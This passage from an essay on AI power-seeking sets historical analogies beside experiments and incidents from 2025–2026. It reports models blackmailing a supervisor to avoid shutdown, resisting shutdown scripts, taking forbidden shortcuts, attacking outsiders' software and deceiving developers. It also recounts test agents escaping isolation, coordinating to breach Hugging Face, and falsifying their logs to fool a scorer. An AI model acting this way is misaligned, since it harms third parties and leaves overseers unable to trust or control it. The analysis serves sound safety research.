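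The right to collect this revenue was called the diwani. The Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, formally granted it to the Company in return for a promised 2.6 million rupees a year, after the Company had won two battles. At Plassey in 1757, its army defeated the nawab, or governor, of Bengal. Much of the nawab's far larger army stood idle because one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to replace him. At Buxar in October 1764, the Company defeated the forces of a later nawab, of the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and of the emperor himself. Shah Alam granted the diwani ten months later.

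Stanger writes that the change was so gradual that few people at the time noticed it. That may be true of the Company's first 150 years, but it is hard to believe of the eight years in which it won Bengal, because the people it defeated in battle certainly noticed.

The grant was still valuable to the Company, even though it already had the stronger army. It gave a foreign business a lawful place in the Mughal system and let it keep using Indian officials to collect the tax. The revenue paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory. Like Pizarro, the Company used force to gain an authority that people already obeyed, but it got that authority in writing and kept it much longer.

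Shah Alam had no means of taking the diwani back. Within about a decade the Company had stopped paying him, and it suffered no consequences. The British Parliament had much more power over the Company. In 1773, when the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, Parliament took the opportunity to regulate it. Parliament later ended the Company's trading monopoly and, in 1858, after a great uprising in India, transferred the Company's powers to the Crown.

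Whether power can be revoked depends on who wants to revoke it. The East India Company's directors and shareholders lived in London, where Parliament could make laws for them. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's power in India, so Indians did not recover it. Similarly, an AI developer might be able to shut down a system that a foreign government had come to depend on, while that government could not.

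The Company's directors in London were in roughly the position of Aguirre's slow chief executive. A letter took around six months to reach India, so they could wait a year for a reply. They often opposed expensive wars, but the Company's men in India had usually started or finished the fighting before instructions arrived. Parliament eventually gained control despite these delays, but it had decades to do so, and the Company's officers thought no faster than members of Parliament.

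Stanger compares the Company to AI firms, not AI systems. Her main example is DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut US government spending, whose staff first got access to federal payment systems to find waste. Within weeks, she writes, there were reports that they could alter government databases. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), where Stanger is a faculty associate, quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns", by which she means people and the companies they run.

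Her essay is therefore evidence about people who gain power through AI, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. Anyone who applies it to an AI system has to say what would take the place of the Company's army. The Company already had soldiers when it received the right to collect taxes. If a government let an AI system collect taxes but kept its own army and police, it could cancel the arrangement much more easily than Shah Alam could.

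### The Enabling Act

In *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), Ben Eisenpress uses Adolf Hitler and Vladimir Putin as examples to argue that an AI takeover could be gradual. Both men gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it step by step. Eisenpress thinks nothing is stopping AI from taking a similar path. The comparison is only a few sentences long and doesn't mention the Enabling Act, the German law of March 1933 that let Hitler's government rule without parliament.

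Hitler received his first share of power in January 1933, when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor. The conservative politicians who arranged this expected to control him. In late February, a fire destroyed the parliament building, and Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The police arrested thousands of Communists. In the election on 5 March, the Nazis won 288 of the 647 seats.

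The Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The cabinet was not supposed to abolish either house of parliament or change the president's powers. The Act was due to expire after four years, or earlier if another government took office. Because it changed the constitution, at least two thirds of the deputies had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote for it.

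Stormtroopers from the Nazi party's private army stood inside and outside the opera house where the deputies met on 23 March. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing, many because they were in prison or had fled. Hermann Göring, who presided, had the rules changed to count deputies absent without an excuse as present, so that a boycott could not block the vote. Hitler promised the Catholic Centre Party that he would respect the churches and the courts. The vote was 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

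The arrests alone did not decide the result. If every missing deputy had attended and voted no, the Act would still have had 444 of 647 votes, or 68.6%, just above two thirds. Without the Centre Party's 72 votes, it would have had only 57.5% in a full chamber, so it needed the consent of people who were not Nazis. Some of them feared violence if they refused, and some hoped a legal arrangement would restrain Hitler better than open lawlessness.

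People grant power only if they know what they are giving up and are free to refuse. The Act looks like a grant because the deputies knew what they were voting for, but someone who hands his wallet to a robber also knows what he is giving away. An AI system that threatened to switch off a city's water supply unless the council gave it more authority would be seizing power, even if the council held a proper vote.

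Parliament could still repeal the Act in theory, but by mid-July 1933 the government had banned the other parties or pressured them into dissolving, and had made the Nazis the only legal party. Later parliaments contained nobody who would vote for repeal. They renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The Act was also supposed to protect the upper house and the president's powers, but the government abolished the upper house in 1934, and Hitler took over the president's powers when Hindenburg died that August. The Allies repealed the Act in September 1945, after defeating Germany.

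### Britain's return of emergency powers

The best-known story of someone giving up emergency power is about Cincinnatus, a Roman farmer who supposedly became dictator, won a war and went home after about two weeks. The story is at least partly legend, and Britain in the Second World War is a better-documented case.

On 22 May 1940, while German troops were advancing through France, a law passed both houses of the British Parliament in a single day. It let the government require people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. The government could already detain people without trial and held more than a thousand. Parliament also repeatedly postponed the general election that was due by 1940.

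Voters removed Prime Minister Winston Churchill in July 1945, less than three months after victory in Europe, and he resigned on the day the results came out. The main emergency law expired early the next year, but some controls continued under other laws. People had to carry identity cards until 1952, and food rationing lasted until 1954.

British members of Parliament could still safely vote against the government. This mattered more than the rule that the government's emergency powers would lapse unless Parliament renewed them, since Germany's Enabling Act had an expiry date too. In May 1940, so many members voted against Neville Chamberlain's government that he resigned even though he had won the vote. His successor, Churchill, faced a vote of no confidence in 1942 and won it. Soldiers and officials obeyed whichever government was lawfully in office, and in 1945 many soldiers voted against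 Churchill.

People could try to recreate these conditions for AI. A company could let an agent's permissions expire every month unless staff renewed them, which would be better than requiring staff to revoke them. But if staff relied on the agent's own account of its performance, their decision would not be very independent. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, whether power was returned would depend on whom those systems obeyed.

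Britain also no longer needed most of these powers after the war. Rationing continued for nine more years partly because food was still scarce. A company's need for a fast and cheap administrator doesn't end the way an emergency normally does, so delegation to AI has no natural moment at which people would expect their authority back. Britain's experience is therefore a less hopeful precedent for ordinary commercial delegation than for powers a government gives an AI system during a war or an epidemic.

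### The limits of historical analogy

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, but Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He argues that three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. Before he had heard of Afonso, he had predicted that there would be a third case. He also says that the conquistadors had few successes but not many failures either.

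Quite a few conquistador expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that tried to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survivors eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, took some 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539 and died there without conquering anything. Afonso de Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513. Cortés later led expeditions to Honduras and California, where Cañizares-Esguerra says "his incompetence shined through". He had far more experience by then than in 1519, which counts against experience as the main explanation for his earlier success.

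Estimating how often a small force succeeds requires a list of every attempt, including those that left few records. Three successes would mean a rate of 30% if ten forces like Pizarro's had tried, but 1% if 300 had. The same problem affects grants of power, since most trading companies never governed a province and many emergency laws have expired without producing a dictator. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". A few successes are enough to show that, but not to estimate how likely an AI takeover is.

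Even a complete list of historical cases would include only human leaders, who need other people to follow them. In late June 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlan killed or captured about 80 Spaniards in one battle, and tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. They came back in July, when the siege was going better. Hitler depended on judges, police officers and soldiers who could in principle have refused his orders. These cases are a useful guide to how an AI system might win or lose human support only while it needs people to run its computers and carry out its plans. If it could do that work with robots and copies of itself, people could no longer stop it by withdrawing their help.

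Human rulers also need food, water and breathable air, as their subjects do, and they usually want enough people alive to work and pay taxes. They could still be cruel, as when the East India Company went on collecting revenue during the Bengal famine of 1770, in which millions of people are thought to have died. But a conqueror who needs workers has a reason to stop short of killing everyone, which an AI system might lack, so history provides little evidence about whether people would survive an AI takeover. For now, AI systems depend on chip factories and power stations that people run, a weakness that no conquistador had.

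Despite these limits, Pizarro's 168 men show that a group can take over a large society without first being stronger than it. The cases also show how grants and seizures of power can follow one another. In Mexico, Tlaxcala's help made the Spaniards strong enough to dominate Tlaxcala later. In Bengal, the Company won battles, and the emperor's grant then gave it the money to fight more. In Germany, the president's appointment of Hitler gave his party control of the police, whom it used against its opponents before parliament voted away its own remaining power.

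In all three cases, someone could have refused to help while it still mattered. The rulers of Tlaxcala could have turned the Spaniards away in July 1520, Mir Jafar could have fought for his nawab in 1757, and Hindenburg could have chosen another chancellor in January 1933. Each was thinking mainly about a nearer rival.

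## Experiments on whether models take power and whether people give it

Historical cases involve only human leaders, but researchers can test AI systems directly. Some put a model in a situation where breaking a rule would be useful and count how often the model breaks it. Others measure when people let an AI system decide for them and how easily it changes their minds. Nobody has run such an experiment with a superintelligence, and some results may not hold for a far more capable system.

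### Resisting shutdown

In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Few real inboxes would combine a threat to the model, a deadline and a secret it could exploit, as these emails did.

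*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) looks more closely at a simpler test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models solved maths problems, using the same command to request each new one. Partway through, the researchers told them that their next request would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

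These models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over all other instructions cut its resistance to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that, to shut down, they only had to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models it was shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the original result better than self-preservation does.

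Thorstad adds that nobody gets hurt if a maths quiz continues, and that we can't tell from a single study of one task whether future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. He is right about this study, but other researchers have since tested many more tasks with clearer rules, and some models still broke the rules.

### Tests that resemble ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks like those a remote office assistant might get. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out and the agent has to keep the team's service from slowing down. It can request more money or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent has to save a training run that a cost control is about to end. It can export the work and ask for an extension, or disable the control.

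Each model did each task three times in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so the overall rate doesn't measure disobedience alone.

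The different versions also help to explain why models break rules. Telling the agent that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the approved route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Carlsmith's framework predicts this, because breaking a rule becomes more attractive when the permitted alternative achieves nothing.

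*SysAdmin* (2026) reports an even lower overall rate of 1.82%, based on an AI judge that looked for power-seeking by seven models under four conditions. To check whether the rate was low only because the judge missed power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and to persist when someone tried to terminate it. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs. If anything, it flagged power-seeking too often, since human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 positive judgments they checked.

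Researchers find far more overstepping when they count every action that the user did not authorise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026) reports tests of four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents. The models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so about equally often whether or not the action caused direct harm, and ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than instructions planted by an attacker. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably reduce overstepping, but having them ask the user before finishing could.

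These rates are not comparable because each team counted something different. Even the lower rates could matter. If a company's agent did 1,000 tasks a day and took a forbidden shortcut in 2% of them, the company would have 20 violations a day to find.

Most of these violations are far closer to an employee cutting corners than to a takeover. They do show that developers' current training methods leave some models willing to break a clear rule when it gets in the way. They are much weaker evidence of how often a superintelligence would do so, because one that planned to take power and recognised the test would have good reason to behave perfectly, as Bostrom's patient strategist would. A low rate of violations is therefore more reassuring about present models than about much more capable ones.

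### GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders

The most serious behaviour in these tests appeared in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed three OpenAI models in simulated security exercises for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Typically, the agent had to break into a specific machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and its instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. The agent's earlier attempts had all failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident.

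Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the outside world by inventing the responses of every computer and person the agent contacted. AISI designed the test after several real incidents, including one of its own. In that incident, AISI reported, agents went beyond the limits of a test in 10 of 122 runs.

Souly and colleagues counted how often the agent tried to put malicious code into third-party open-source software as a way to reach its target. GPT-6 Astra attempted this in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

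The 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in normal use, because the researchers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity and had asked a model to write scenarios likely to provoke it. In the ten scenarios that provoked it most, Astra carried it out fully in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49.

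That supports Thorstad's view that clear instructions matter a great deal. But they aren't enough, since Astra still attacked a stranger's software in about 8% of runs after the researchers had plainly forbidden it.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. No operator was there, and an automatic reply told Astra to go on and use its best judgement. Astra treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

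Nobody had authorised these attacks, so under the definitions used here they were attempts at seizure. But the log would contain a request followed by what looked like approval. Asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if somebody reads the request, and a busy employee who clicked "proceed" every time would leave a very similar log. An investigator would have to work out whether that employee had understood what the agent was asking for.

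OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. In its tests of web browsing and professional computer work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but both results could be correct, because a model could become more careful with an office worker's files and less careful during a hacking exercise, where its task is to break in.

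### Whether the models knew they were in a test

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, correctly pointed out some mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes cited those mistakes as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that recognising the simulation may have caused some of the attacks, and perhaps part of the increase from one model to the next.

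However, Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the mistakes it reported did not exist. In one run, it miscounted the 64 characters in a file's digital fingerprint as 63 and decided the fingerprint was fake. Calling the world a simulation may sometimes have been an excuse for an attack Astra would have made anyway.

Besides, a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In some security tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if people can mislead it, or if it can reach that belief by mistake on its own.

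Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer than it is. The news site Transformer notes that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when someone is evaluating it, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. OpenAI distinguishes between a model that only reasons about how it is graded or monitored and one that acts on that reasoning and undermines the result. The second kind of model is much worse, but harder to detect if it leaves its reasons out of the text researchers can read. The true rate of bad behaviour could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in a test.

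### Finishing a task and wanting power

Critics of such tests also object that a model trying to finish its task does not have power as its goal. This is a fair description of Astra, which attacked other people's software to solve an exercise. Nothing suggests that it planned to use the access afterwards.

An agent that breaks into a stranger's project to finish an exercise is, like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, seeking power only as a means to another goal. This is much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

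Once the agent has the hidden text, though, more power is of no use to it. None of these experiments tested whether models have the long-term goals that Carlsmith's argument depends on, and they could hardly have done so, because they covered either a few hours of simulated time at most or a single piece of work.

A system that tries to take power also needs the ability to succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of whether models could take over a computer network when told to attack it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target as the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security and no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

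The network had no security staff to notice the attack, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, GPT-6 Astra had shown that it could break into a protected network when told to. This makes its tendency to attack outsiders without instructions, which appeared in the earlier simulation, more worrying than it would be in a weaker model.

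### When people let an AI system decide

People who answer surveys usually want to stay in charge. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults who had already used AI, asking about 45 possible jobs for AI agents in nine areas of life. Many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of the work if a person stayed involved or had the final say. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that job, or expected to save money. In its review of earlier research, *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) also reports that people strongly prefer AI to assist them rather than take full control.

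*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that people who ask for the final say in a survey may act differently when they have to make decisions in real time. It also cites research in which people became more willing to delegate to AI as it improved, particularly when a task was difficult.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand decisions to an AI system in simulated tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images. The more accurate they believed the system was, the more often they delegated. Knowing more about AI did not reliably change how often they did so.

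As participants saw how well the system did, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, would require. People who update this slowly would take longer to trust a good new system, which gives institutions some time to prepare, but they might also leave a system in charge for too long after it got worse.

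If belief in a system's accuracy drives delegation, people would presumably delegate a lot to a superintelligence, whose accuracy would be obvious in most everyday work. Sabien's argument relies on much the same idea. But people care about more than accuracy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants programmed an agent to play a game for them. In bargaining games, people acted more fairly through an agent than in person. In another game, where a group had to reach a shared target, most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. The review suggests this may be because some players had gained much more than others.

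Moral advice is a harder case because people can't easily check whether it was right. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose persuasion experiments come next, cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett titled *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

Short experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people stop checking an AI system's decisions. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions. A participant who sees 50 decisions has only about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake. An employee might see hundreds of correct decisions before the first bad one, and have stopped checking by then. An experimenter can add more mistakes, but then the system no longer resembles the reliable one that people would be tempted to leave unchecked.

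The participants also had no competitors, so they lost very little by keeping a decision for themselves, unlike Sabien's cautious trading firm. These experiments can show what people prefer when they are free to choose, but Sabien and Aguirre expect competition to override that preference.

### Whether an AI system can talk people into it

An AI system that lacks authority can ask for it, and current models are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their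 partner was a human or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
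|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly through volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. A firm worried about persuasion could therefore limit how much an agent writes to the staff who control its access. A superintelligence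 might not need volume, though, since it could be better at choosing a single argument.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI persuasion but do not refute it. The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against a person's interests. A manager who gives away an administrator password, by contrast, risks his job. The participants were also talking to strangers, and someone they knew and trusted might have influenced them more than the debaters did.

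When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. This decline is reassuring about elections, where an opinion has to last until polling day, but less so about access to computers, because a permission stays in force after the person who gave it has stopped believing the argument for it.

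Participants could barely tell when the persuader was making things up. Whether they felt it had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A manager tricked into giving up a password would therefore probably feel as well informed as one who had been given true reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their experiments measure how well models can persuade, not whether they would manipulate people on their own initiative. In AISI's simulation, Astra tried to deceive software developers without being told to, but another AI model played the developers. None of these experiments paired a model that chose to manipulate someone with a real person who could refuse. Companies already send their employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks. They could run a similar drill in which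 an agent asks staff for access it does not need, and count how many grant it.

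## Incidents in which AI agents reached systems they were not authorised to use

AI agents have also broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to. The best-documented case was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack that August. It also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details.

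### What OpenAI gave the agents and what they took

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on an isolated computer, and let some of them work for days. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

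The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. But OpenAI let them install software from a shared internal store, and they used it to get much further:

| What the agents had | How they got it |
|---|---|
| Isolated computers and the software store | OpenAI gave them access |
| A message board | They left notes in the store, using the permissions they had for installing software |
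| The internet | They exploited flaws in the store |
| Logins for Hugging Face | They found them online, where users had exposed them |
| Hugging Face's servers and private code | They broke in, using the logins and previously unknown flaws |
| Control of an OpenAI research cluster | They broke in |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords for databases and the company's messaging platform. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

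The break-ins were plainly seizures. The message board is harder to classify, because the agents created it without bypassing any access controls. OpenAI had let them write to the store but had not authorised them to talk to each other, so this was also a seizure, though it relied entirely on permissions people had granted. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to give the agents fewer permissions or a separate store each, because fixing the store's flaws would not have stopped them from creating the board.

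The people who accidentally exposed logins online didn't grant the agents access either, because they didn't know an agent would use them. But the agents relied on this carelessness, as well as their own skill, to reach Hugging Face.

### How 1,200 agents came to work together

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which would make those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

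The agents soon divided up the work. One that could run for a long time gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted on the board while it was active. Others made rules for claiming a job, pausing another agent's work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But one agent announced a risky plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it heard none.

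On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90% joined.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their instructions. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

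No person had given any of these agents authority over the others, yet they often followed each other's orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. Another agent replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to each other through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to channels they had improvised. Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of pressure.

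None of the agents told a human. A search of all the records found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A clearly marked way to report problems might have helped, since a single report on 8 July could have prevented the attack.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer, the program that marks the answers, did not check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to make this check, so they spent days looking for ways to trick it.

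Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

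The motive matters because "power-seeking" can describe several things. The attack was misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, since the agents' flawed aims led them to gain access that OpenAI never intended. It also fits the first two of Thorstad's three claims, since power seemed useful for the agents' goal and they pursued it. It provides no support for his third claim, that such agents would continue until humanity had permanently lost its power, because an agent that only wants to know how its test will be marked has no reason to keep using Hugging Face after it passes.

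Some agents came closer to collecting power for general use. OpenAI found that they stopped looking for what would help with their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which is harder to dismiss than a single agent taking a shortcut.

However, the agents gave up survival surprisingly easily. Several ran experiments that were likely to crash their own computers or ruin their tasks, because the results would help others. One received permission for such an experiment on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it went ahead. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little reason to keep running. An agent that values survival only as a means to a goal should give it up when it no longer serves that goal.

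The agents' training is a more ordinary explanation for much of this. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model and found that the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around obstacles, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no option for this. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and got the reward.

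Pessimists argue that training will teach models to seek power. Amodei dismissed this argument as vague, but the Hugging Face attack makes it look more concrete. If the behaviour came from rewarding it, however, developers may be able to reduce it by no longer rewarding it. The attack is therefore better evidence that current training can produce power-seeking than that every capable system will seek power.

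The attack is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI's public products would do the same. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in those products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but developers will keep testing their most capable models with the filters off, because otherwise they can't find out what the models can do.

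### How people found out and regained control

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages through the software store. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic took the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

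Nobody at OpenAI decided to let agents attack another company. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. But people had known on 27 June that the agents were exceeding their limits, and had let them continue when they could easily have stopped them. Describing the incident purely as a seizure would leave out this decision.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, it said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

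Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. People who rely on AI to keep up with other AI systems may therefore find it unavailable when they need it.

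On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It learned that its own agents were responsible only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI's network too. An alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet following the rebuild, led to an investigation. On 20 July, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model.

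OpenAI has since corrected parts of its account. It first described the stronger model as pre-release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the August report describes it as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also clarified that GPT-6 Astra was not involved and that incidents at AISI and the security firm Irregular were separate.

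The agents had developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified entries. The agents seem to have meant these to fool the scorer, and the researchers found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. But the researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

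### When people open the door by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic had checked 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened.

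People had accidentally given the agents access to the real internet through a configuration error, so they did not have to escape from anything. But the agents took the access to the three organisations, none of which had agreed to be part of a test.

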